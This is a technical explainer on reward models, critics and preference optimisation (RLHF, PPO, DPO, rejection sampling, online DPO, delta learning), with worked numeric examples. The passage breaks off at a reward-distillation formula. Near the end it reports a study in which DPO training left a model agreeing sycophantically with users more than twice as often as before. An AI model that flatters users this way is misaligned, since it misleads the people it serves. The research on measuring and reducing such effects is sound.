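# Reward models in preference optimisation, and how they differ from critics in reinforcement learning

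## What reward models, value functions and critics predict

Reward models and critics are neural networks that developers use to train a language model to give responses people prefer. A reward model takes a prompt and a finished response and outputs a score. A critic takes a prompt, usually with the first part of a response, and predicts the average reward the language model will receive if it continues from that point. The two are easy to confuse because developers usually build both from a copy of a language model, with one added layer that turns the model's internal state into a number.

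Reward models and critics are both used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, train a reward model on human comparisons between responses, and then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to raise the reward model's scores for the language model's own responses. The critic is part of PPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can pursue the same goal by training the language model on the comparisons with a supervised loss, without a separate reward model or a critic. This method, DPO, started preference optimisation, a family of supervised methods that train on compared or scored responses. Later methods in the family use reward scores again, and a few also need a value function, which is the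 quantity a critic estimates.

### The policy, the reference model and preference pairs

The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before this stage of training, usually taken after fine-tuning on example answers. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels come from people or another AI system.

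Readers can check every formula below by hand using a prompt with only three possible responses, though real prompts have vastly more. The reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response is also the least likely.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score r, and the probability that a labeller picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

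P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the example, C beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and beats A with probability σ(2) = 0.881. Labellers who follow this model pick the worse response fairly often when the scores are close.

To train the reward model, developers run it on both responses of each pair, take the score at the last token, and adjust the network to reduce the average of

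−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

With the scores above, a pair in which the labeller chose C over A has a loss of 0.127. A pair with the opposite label has a loss of 2.127 and produces a much larger gradient. Over many pairs, the scores settle at values where the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the rewards of A, B and C leaves it unchanged. This makes data collection easier because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, the people who label the data need not give consistent absolute ratings. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent reward functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same best policy. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore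 not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Some developers shift the scores to average zero before reinforcement learning, but the comparisons do not determine the zero point.

### Reward minus a penalty for moving away

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average E runs over responses sampled from the policy. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two drift apart. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text like the text in its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The number β sets the strength. In the textbook *Reinforcement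 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) the trade-off is between a large β, which keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one, which leaves the optimiser freer to chase reward.

When β is 1 in the example, a policy that stays at the reference model gets an average reward of 0.7 and has no penalty. A policy that always answers C, the best response, gets a reward of 2 but has a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.609. This leaves 0.391, which is less than the reference model's 0.7.

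The best policy lies between these extremes, and it has an exact formula:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. The partition function Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Optimal probability |
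|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | Z = 2.793 | 1.000 |

A short piece of algebra shows why nothing beats this policy. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective turns it, for any policy π, into

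β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_opt. So the formula gives the unique optimal policy, whose average reward minus penalty is exactly β log Z(x). This maximum is the soft value of the prompt. In the example it is log 2.793 = 1.027, since the optimal policy has an average reward of 1.350 and a penalty of 0.323.

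For a real language model, nobody can compute Z(x) this way, because the sum runs over every possible string of tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation, which made the closed form hard to use directly.

### How DPO gets rid of Z

DPO uses the equation for the reward that the algebra above has already produced, and applies it to a preference pair. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both have the same Z(x). Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

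r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π_opt(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π_opt(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))

The Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except this difference. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy in training in the place of the unknown optimum:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)))

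Every term is now a probability that a language model computes in an ordinary forward pass. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) gives the same derivation and names two practical advantages: training needs no separate reward model, and the supervised loss works on data collected beforehand.

The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward of a response. For the optimal policy in the example, it is −1.027 for A, −0.027 for B and 0.973 for C. These are the true rewards 0, 1 and 2 minus the soft value, so the gaps between them are still 1. DPO recovers the reward function up to one constant per prompt, which the comparisons cannot determine. Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward this way loses no generality. The DPO formula represents each set of equivalent reward functions by the one whose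 partition function equals 1.

Each update raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). At the start the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. As training goes on, the weight falls for pairs whose chosen response has the higher implicit reward and rises for pairs whose rejected response does. When the policy reaches the optimum, the comparisons of A with C have C as the chosen response in 88.1% of labels, each with weight 0.119, and A in the other 11.9%, each with weight 0.881. Share times weight is the same for both groups, so their updates cancel and the policy stops changing.

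That balance depends on the minority labels, but many datasets have only one label per pair. If C is the chosen response in the only comparison with A, no label limits how far training favours C over A. Fisch and colleagues study a simplified setting in which each response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair. They show that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's, relative to the reference model, grows without limit. A larger β can slow this growth but does not cap it. The closed form is exact, but DPO is exact only to the extent that the labels reflect real preference frequencies.

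### Value, critic, baseline and advantage

PPO optimises the same objective by trial and error. It samples responses from the policy, scores them, and makes the ones that score well compared with a value function more likely.

In general reinforcement learning, an agent moves through states, takes actions and collects rewards. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, define the value of a state, V(s), as the expected total reward when the agent starts there and follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the same expectation with the first action fixed to a. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, apply this framework to text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents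 a coarser view as the usual one for RLHF, in which the whole response is a single action and the reward model scores it once.

On the coarse view, the example has one state, the prompt. The prompt's value under the reference model is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. For the finer view, suppose that B and C open with the same token and A with a different one. After the shared token, the reference model continues to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, so the value of that prefix is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. After A's opening token, the value is 0.

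A critic is a network that estimates such values, because a real prefix has too many continuations to list. Developers train it by regression. The critic outputs a number for each prefix of a sampled response, and training reduces the squared difference between that number and the return that followed. The prediction that minimises the average squared error is the mean of the outcomes. If the critic is trained repeatedly on this prompt, with outcomes 0, 1 and 2 in the reference model's proportions, its prediction therefore moves towards their mean, 0.7.

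PPO uses the critic's output as a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward before the update. Without a baseline, the simplest policy-gradient update multiplies the gradient of a response's log probability by its reward. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes this as ordinary supervised training on the model's own responses, with each one weighted by its reward. The method is correct on average but very noisy, and the reward model's arbitrary zero point can make the noise far worse. If three responses have rewards of 10, 11 and 12, the update strongly pushes up the probability of whichever one is sampled, even the worst, and it favours the best response only when averaged over many samples.

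Subtracting a baseline b(x) removes much of the noise in the update without changing its average. As Shen and colleagues show, the baseline's average contribution is b(x) times the sum of π(y | x) · ∇log π(y | x) over all responses, which equals b(x) times the gradient of the summed probabilities. That gradient is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The argument requires samples from the current policy and a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response.

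To measure the gain in the example, suppose the policy has one adjustable number per response, and a softmax turns the three numbers into probabilities. The update to C's number from a single sampled response averages 0.26 in every version below, and only the spread around that average changes.

| Rewards of A, B and C | Baseline | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | none | 0.26 | 0.68 |
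| 10, 11, 12 | none | 0.26 | 4.67 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 10.7 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action turns out than the policy's average from the same state. For whole responses, the advantages under the reference model are −0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.3 for C, and their probability-weighted average is zero. Values at prefixes divide each response's advantage among its tokens. Choosing the opening token that B and C share raises the value from 0.7 to 1.4, an advantage of 0.7. Continuing to C then adds 0.6, while continuing to B subtracts 0.4, so the totals are again 1.3 for C and 0.3 for B. PPO's advantage calculation assigns this kind of token-level credit, using the critic's estimates instead of exact values.

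### A reward model and a critic side by side

| | Reward model | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt and finished response | Prompt and the response so far, or the prompt alone |
| Output | Score of this particular response | Average reward still to come under the current policy |
| Training data | Preference pairs | Responses sampled from the policy, with their rewards |
| Target while the policy trains | Normally fixed | Moves with the policy |

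The difference in input has exceptions among both reward models and critics. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the standard outcome reward model, which gives one score to the completed text, from process reward models, which score intermediate reasoning steps. A critic normally outputs a value at every token position in a single pass, but some critics evaluate only the prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) includes one for comparison, which reads up to the last prompt token and outputs a single number.

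A reward model's network also computes a number at every position, but with standard training the numbers before the final token do not work as a critic's predictions. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven reward models with the usual Bradley-Terry loss at the final token and tested how often they ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. Their accuracy was 83.9% to 93.5% at the final token, but 48.0% to 60.1% halfway through the responses, where guessing gives 50%. Half a response holds less information than a whole one, but that explains only part of the fall, since a different training loss raised the largest model's accuracy at the halfway point from 60.1% to 88.9%. The standard loss depends only on the final output, so it does not train the intermediate outputs to predict anything.

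A reward model gives C a score of 2 whatever the policy is, but a critic's estimate for a prefix depends on the policy that will complete the text. The same half-written proof has a high value under a policy that usually completes proofs correctly and a low value under one that usually fails to. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic in PPO-style RLHF predicts future reward with the KL penalty included, not just the reward model's score. Shen and colleagues describe a setup in which every token receives its own penalty, −β log(π / π_ref), and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The critic estimates the sum of the penalties and score still to come.

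Because the critic's predictions depend on the policy, developers treat the two networks differently during reinforcement learning. They freeze the reward model, which, as Besta and colleagues put it, keeps the objective stationary. They retrain the critic after each batch of responses because each update to the policy changes the expected returns. In the example, the average reward rises from 0.7 under the reference model to 1.350 under the optimal policy. A critic that still predicted 0.7 would make average responses look better than expected.

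The reward model's target can also change when RLHF is repeated in rounds. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes an iterative version in which developers collect new human comparisons of the updated policy's responses and use them to refine the reward model. The reward model's target changes between rounds, when people supply new labels, whereas the critic's target changes whenever the policy does, without new labels.

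### Why there are two kinds of value

The single prompt in the example has two values. The ordinary value, 0.7, is the average reward that a particular policy achieves, in this case the reference model. The soft value, 1.027, is the highest average reward that any policy could achieve after subtracting the penalty.

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, write the soft value as

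V_soft(x) = β log E_ref[exp(r(x, y) / β)]

where the average runs over responses from the reference model. The partition function is then simply exp(V_soft(x) / β). They trace the expression to earlier work on "soft" reinforcement learning. The exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, so the result is never below the plain average and never above the highest reward, and β decides where it falls in between.

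| β | Optimal probability of A | of B | of C | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.839 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.306 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.027 |
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.731 |

With a weak penalty, the policy can put almost all its probability on C, and the soft value approaches 2. With a strong penalty, the policy must stay close to the reference model, and the soft value approaches 0.7. The soft value depends only on the reward model, the reference model and β, so training the policy does not change it.

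A PPO critic estimates the ordinary value, for the current policy and with the penalty included. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty is zero and the correct value for the prompt is 0.7. By the algebra for the objective, the correct value throughout training is the soft value minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy to the optimal one. As PPO approaches the optimum, the critic's target rises from 0.7 towards the soft value of 1.027, and the two are equal only at the optimum. There, every response has the same value after its penalty. C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.973 for being more likely than under the reference model. A has a reward of 0 and gains 1.027 for being less likely. Both total 1.027, as does B, so all advantages are zero and so is the average update.

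DPO can be trained without computing the number 1.027, because it cancels from every pair. Rafailov and colleagues use this to argue against actor-critic methods, such as PPO, which train a policy together with a critic. They rewrite the RLHF objective with the soft value subtracted from the reward, and observe that without the subtraction the policy gradient can have high variance. They add that a learned value function can be subtracted instead but may be hard to optimise, and that some earlier projects used the reward of one human-written answer as a rough substitute. The argument is sound about variance, but it conflates the soft value with the value a PPO critic learns. The critic is trained to predict the current policy's average return, which does not require finding log Z. PPO can use this average because subtracting any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average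 update unchanged.

Cancelling the soft value requires two responses to the same prompt, so that one reward can be subtracted from the other. With a single response and its score, the equation r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + V_soft(x) still contains V_soft(x), which is a separate unknown for each prompt.

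## Choosing and labelling preference pairs with reward scores

The soft value cancels whenever a loss compares two responses to the same prompt, so the simplest way to use a reward model in preference optimisation is to keep the DPO loss and use the scores only to build the preference pairs. People compare responses once to train the reward model, which can then label as many new pairs as developers have the compute to sample, including pairs of responses from the policy itself.

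### One round of training

A round has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score every response with the reward model.
3. Take a high-scoring response as the chosen one and a lower-scoring response as the rejected one.
4. Train the policy with DPO on these pairs.

In iterative DPO, developers repeat the steps with the newly trained policy. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional version, which takes a set of responses, often five, and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

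The number of samples matters because a pair can only contain responses that the policy has produced. In the three-response example, the best response, C, has a probability of 0.2 under the reference model. The chance of sampling C at least once is 36% with two samples, 67% with five and 97% with sixteen. Without C, the only possible pair is B over A. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of sample number on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. In this benchmark, a judge model (a language model prompted to assess responses) compares the policy's answers to 805 questions with a fixed set of answers, and the win rate is corrected for length. The untrained model had a win rate of 23.8%. Training on the best and worst of two samples raised it to 31.9%, and training on the best and worst of five raised it to 45.2%.

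In later rounds, developers also have to choose a reference model. If they keep the original one, every round aims at the same optimal policy, and the new rounds only supply fresher data. If they replace it with the latest policy, the penalty starts again from zero each round, which weakens the overall penalty even though β stays the same. Solving two such rounds exactly multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r / β) twice, which gives the same result as one round with half the β. In the example, two rounds at β = 1 bring the probability of C to 0.801, the same value as a single round at β = 0.5.

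### Which ranks to pair

Pairing the best response with the worst gives the largest possible gap in reward. Another option is to pair the best with a random one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, a study from NVIDIA, did this for 120,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gaps are:

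| Samples per prompt | Best against worst | Best against a random other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13σ | 1.13σ |
| 5 | 2.33σ | 1.45σ |
| 20 | 3.73σ | 1.97σ |
| 200 | 5.49σ | 2.76σ |

A larger gap in reward scores makes the label more reliable but does not always produce a better policy. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number of samples and kept pairing the best with the worst, the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

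To find out which ranks work best, they sampled 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores for each prompt. They picked out seven responses: the highest scorer, the lowest scorer, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These make 21 possible pairings. Training four starting models on each pairing produced 84 policies, all scored with the same reward model. A smaller run with 400 samples per prompt gave these win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

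| Rejected response | Chosen: highest scorer | Chosen: near μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scorer | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Near μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues' table supports a looser rule than their conclusion that a rejected response near μ − 2σ is crucial. When the chosen response is the highest scorer, every rejected response between μ − 2σ and μ gives about the same win rate, given a standard error of up to 1.8 points on 805 questions. Results are much worse when the rejected response is either the worst of all or nearly as good as the chosen one. The similar results between μ − 2σ and μ also support pairing the best response with a random one when there are many samples, because a random response scores μ on average.

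It is less clear why the worst response makes a poor rejected example. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, since best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked but a worse policy. They also argue mathematically that the gap between the extreme scores grows with the number of samples, so the log σ term in the loss flattens out and the training signal fades. This argument is mistaken because the DPO loss contains implicit rewards, which start at zero for every pair, rather than the reward model's scores. A wide gap in scores can flatten the loss only if the policy also learns quickly to tell the two responses apart. That could happen if the worst of several hundred samples is garbled or cut short, but the study does not examine what those samples look like.

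In their practical recipe, the rejected response is the worst of five random samples and the chosen response is the best of all n. They describe the worst of five as an approximation of μ − 2σ, though for normally distributed rewards it averages only 1.16σ below the mean. The results in the table suggest that this discrepancy hardly matters. As n rose from 5 to 200, all four models improved, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The gain is modest given the extra sampling. The best policy trained with the highest-scoring of 400 samples as the chosen response reached 49.1%, compared with 45.2% in their own five-sample run and 48.2% in an earlier paper's five-sample run on the same model.

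The poor results for close pairs support a different filter, which discards pairs whose scores differ by less than a set minimum. By the Bradley-Terry formula, labellers would agree with the label 88.1% of the time when the gap is 2, but only 52.5% of the time when it is 0.1. The drawback is that the filter removes prompts whose responses all score alike, including prompts where every response is bad.

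### Sampling pairs with statistical rejection

Best-of-n selection follows the reward model wherever it leads, without any penalty for unusual responses. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, propose a gentler method, RSO, which selects responses with the probabilities that the optimal policy would give them. Computing those probabilities requires the partition function, but sampling from them does not. The method draws a response from the reference model and keeps it with probability

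exp((r(x, y) − r_max) / β)

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates. When β is 1 in the example, the method always keeps C, keeps B with probability 0.368 and keeps A with probability 0.135. Multiplying by the reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gives 0.200, 0.110 and 0.068. Of the responses that remain, 52.9% are C, 29.2% are B and 17.9% are A, exactly as under the optimal policy. A very small β keeps only the top scorer, which is best-of-n selection, and a very large β keeps everything.

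Liu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt, kept 8 distinct ones by this rule and grouped them into pairs. They used a reward model that compares two responses directly, both to select the 8 responses and to label the pairs. It agreed with human labels on 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs.

Liu and colleagues argue for the method on the grounds that DPO estimates the optimal policy, and that the best data for estimating a distribution are samples from it. They also note that the equation behind DPO holds for any two responses, regardless of their source. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, the source of the pairs would not matter as long as they covered every response. It does matter when data is limited, because DPO fits the pairs in its dataset most closely and the finished policy will write responses like those of the optimal policy.

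The experiments compared three sources of pairs, with the same DPO loss for each. The win rates below come from a judge model that compared each policy's output with a human-written or human-approved text.

| Source of pairs | Summaries, 770M model | Summaries, 11B model | Dialogue, 770M model | Dialogue, 11B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human comparisons | 67.7% | 85.0% | 24.0% | 52.8% |
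| New samples from the reference model | 69.0% | 85.7% | 39.6% | 66.8% |
| RSO samples | 71.9% | 86.0% | 41.0% | 70.3% |

On dialogue, most of the improvement came from labelling new samples with the reward model, and rejection sampling added 1.4 to 3.5 points. Human raters favoured rejection sampling more strongly than the judge model did. When they picked the best of three summaries from the smaller models, they chose RSO's 48% of the time, compared with 21% for those from the policy trained on existing comparisons and 10% for those from the policy trained on ordinary new samples. The human and judge-model results therefore differ on whether new samples improve summaries without rejection sampling.

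Liu and colleagues also tried favouring high-reward responses more strongly by using a tournament, in which winners face each other in further rounds until one response remains. Adding a tournament to RSO raised the win rate measured by the reward model from 92.4% to 93.4%, but the win rate measured by the judge model stayed at about 72%. A tournament among all 64 ordinary samples reached 71.1% with the judge, close to RSO's 71.9%, so a simpler method that favours high-reward responses gives much of the benefit.

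### Labelling new pairs at every step

RSO builds its dataset once, before DPO training starts, so by the end of training the policy may generate quite different responses from those in the dataset. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish this mismatch from one that can exist at the start, when the dataset comes from a different model than the starting policy. Iterative DPO reduces both mismatches by collecting new responses every round, and online DPO collects them for every batch.

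At each training step, Guo and colleagues' algorithm samples two responses to a prompt from the current policy, uses a judge model to choose the better one, and updates the policy with the DPO loss on that pair. It runs the judge on the pair in both orders and averages the results to cancel any bias towards either position. The reference model stays fixed at the original model throughout training. A reward model could label the pairs instead, but Guo and colleagues point out that it is trained on data from older policies, so its scores may become less accurate as the policy changes.

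Online DPO still differs from reinforcement learning in how it computes the update. The current policy generates the responses, so changing the policy also changes the data, but the update treats each pair of responses as if it came from a fixed dataset. Online DPO therefore needs no policy gradient, and so no critic to reduce the gradient's noise.

A judge model also makes the labelling rule easy to change, whereas changing a reward model's rule would normally mean retraining it. When Guo and colleagues instructed the judge to prefer shorter responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, while quality stayed above that of the starting model. In human evaluations, online versions of DPO and two related methods beat their offline versions about 66% of the time.

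The drawback is that developers must generate and label text throughout training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists active learning as another approach, in which the training procedure selects which cases to send to annotators. This suits human labels, which are too expensive to collect for every batch.

### How developers label their pairs

Several prominent open models were trained with DPO on labels that did not come from a reward model. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO on pairs of responses that people had compared, and discarded pairs whose responses were similar in quality. It used its reward model to select responses for supervised fine-tuning. For Tülu 3, released the same year, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) collected responses from many models and had a judge model rate them.

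*Olmo 3* (2025) describes Ai2's next generation of models. It explains that rating responses from a varied pool works less well for models that write long reasoning before they answer, because few open models of that kind exist. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ai2 therefore skipped the rating step. It took every chosen response from Qwen3 32B, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, and every rejected response from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. The label depends only on which model wrote the response. Ai2 calls this delta learning, after earlier work by Geng and colleagues, because it relies on the difference in quality between the two responses.

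More supervised fine-tuning on the large model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but using the same kind of responses as the chosen half of DPO pairs improved it. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 75.8 to 81.9. Both gains are far larger than the variation Ai2 measured between repeated evaluations. However, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 83.9 to 80.6. Neither response in a pair comes from the policy being trained, so DPO can work without sampling from that policy. *Olmo 3* does not report a comparison with reward-model labels on the same reasoning data, so it is unclear whether those would have worked better.

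A fixed pair of models produces labels that are right on average, but nobody checks each one, and some of the small model's answers may be better than the large model's. Ai2 filtered the chosen responses by topic and removed those that mentioned other developers' models, but left the rejected ones unfiltered. The two models also differ in style and habits, and DPO trains on every consistent difference, whether or not it relates to quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tests this risk on a one-billion-parameter model and finds that datasets built from other single pairs of models gave consistently low performance. It also draws the chosen and rejected responses from several models each, so that the policy cannot rely as easily on the habits of one.

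Ai2 combined methods to build the DPO data for the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the data contain 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models, 125,000 pairs labelled by a GPT judge model and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The study also found that after DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often as before. Training only on the judge's pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on the Qwen pairs. Individual judgements thus seem to filter out some differences that come from the choice of models, though a judge adds its own preferences.

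Other developers now reuse Ai2's pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the Olmo 3 reasoning data for DPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The first attempt left the model less accurate than before DPO, although the same recipe had not harmed a model without this design. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks, DPO improved helpfulness while preserving reasoning.

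### What a label leaves out

When developers turn two reward scores into a preference label, they lose both the size of the gap and the level of the scores. At the start of training, DPO gives the same weight to pairs with scores of 9 and 1, 9 and 8.9, and 2 and 1. The second pair trains the policy to avoid a response almost as good as the chosen one, and the third trains it to favour a response that may be poor.

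A minimum gap would remove the second pair but treat the first and third alike if both passed the threshold. Removing the third requires judging absolute quality. Scores from a standard Bradley-Terry reward model can't be used for this across prompts, because the comparisons don't fix the zero point for each prompt. Developers need a model trained on absolute ratings or a judge with a fixed grading scale. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) describes binary labels as a bottleneck for judge models. Its method has the judge score each response instead, then uses the scores to weight the responses in training.

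Labelling pairs by reward score also removes the minority labels that stop DPO at the right gap. In the example, C is always labelled as preferred over A and B, although people would prefer it only 88.1% and 73.1% of the time, respectively. Nothing then limits the implicit gap, as with datasets that have one label per pair. Sun and colleagues show this by writing DPO as a method that matches the implicit gap to a target of infinity. In practice, training ends long before that, and *Olmo 3* reports that early stopping is important for good results. But the stopping point limits the gap for all pairs together, whatever their scores.

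One remedy is to draw each label at random, according to the probability that people would choose each response. This restores the correct gaps on average, but deliberately makes some labels wrong. A variant called conservative DPO achieves a similar effect without random draws by assuming that every label is correct with a fixed probability c. Setting c to 0.881 gives a target gap of 2, but it gives the same target to C over B, where the true gap is 1. The reward model already gives the right gap for each pair, so a loss can use that gap directly, without random labels or a shared target.

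## Training on the size of the reward difference

A loss that trains on the size of the reward difference reaches its minimum at a finite difference for each pair of responses. When every pair has a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows. It also doesn't limit how much probability moves to responses outside the dataset.

### The policies that minimise the DPO loss

Fisch and colleagues show that DPO's gaps grow without limit in a simplified setting. In that setting, the policies that minimise the loss are those that give rejected responses zero probability and chosen responses any probability above zero. Training can push the probability of rejected responses towards zero but not all the way there. The loss does not require chosen responses to be likely, so a policy can put nearly all its probability on responses that no labeller saw and still have a loss close to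 zero.

Suppose the dataset for the three-response example contains one comparison, in which the labeller chose C over B, and a policy answers A 99.9% of the time, C 0.1% of the time and B about once in a billion. When β is 1, the implicit reward is −5.3 for C and −19.5 for B, and the DPO loss is below one millionth. This policy almost always gives the worst response, A, yet its loss is far lower than the 0.313 of the optimal policy for the true rewards, which is the policy RLHF aims for.

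A larger β does not prevent this. β scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but that penalty is finite, and even a policy that always answers C has a penalty of only 1.609β. The reward it has to outweigh is unbounded, because if every label puts C above B, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data perfectly only with an infinite reward gap. In the DPO loss, β multiplies the log ratio, so with a tenfold larger β the policy reaches a given loss with a tenth of the change in that ratio. The loss still falls with every further increase in the gap.

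This result describes the policies that minimise the loss, but training may not reach the worst of them. If the policy has one adjustable number per response, each update on the example pair raises C's number and lowers B's, so C ends up with almost all the probability. But language models share parameters between responses, so training can take a worse path.

Fisch and colleagues show this with a bag-of-words model, which picks each word independently from one set of word probabilities. Suppose the chosen response is "the food was good", the rejected one is "the food was bad", and the vocabulary is just these five words, all equally likely at first. The updates depend only on the difference in word counts, so they raise the score of "good", lower the score of "bad" by the same amount and leave the other scores unchanged. But probabilities must sum to one, so as the probability of "good"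 rises, the probabilities of "the", "food" and "was" fall too.

| Score of "good" | Implicit gap (β = 1) | Probability of "the food was good" | Probability of "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.22% | 0.97% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.06% | 24% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.007% | 57% |

The chosen sentence becomes slightly more likely at first, but then its probability collapses, even though the DPO loss improves throughout. Fisch and colleagues prove that in this kind of model every update lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability. The collapse is faster when the two responses are similar, because the few words that differ must then account for the whole gap. Early stopping is therefore a compromise, because similar pairs may degenerate before the policy has learned much from dissimilar ones. Real language models are far more flexible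 than a bag of words, but several groups have also seen the probability of chosen responses fall during DPO training.

### Matching the reward gap

The remedy that Fisch and colleagues propose is reward distillation, which trains the policy's implicit reward gap to equal the gap given by a reward model:

distillation loss = [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − (β log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))]²

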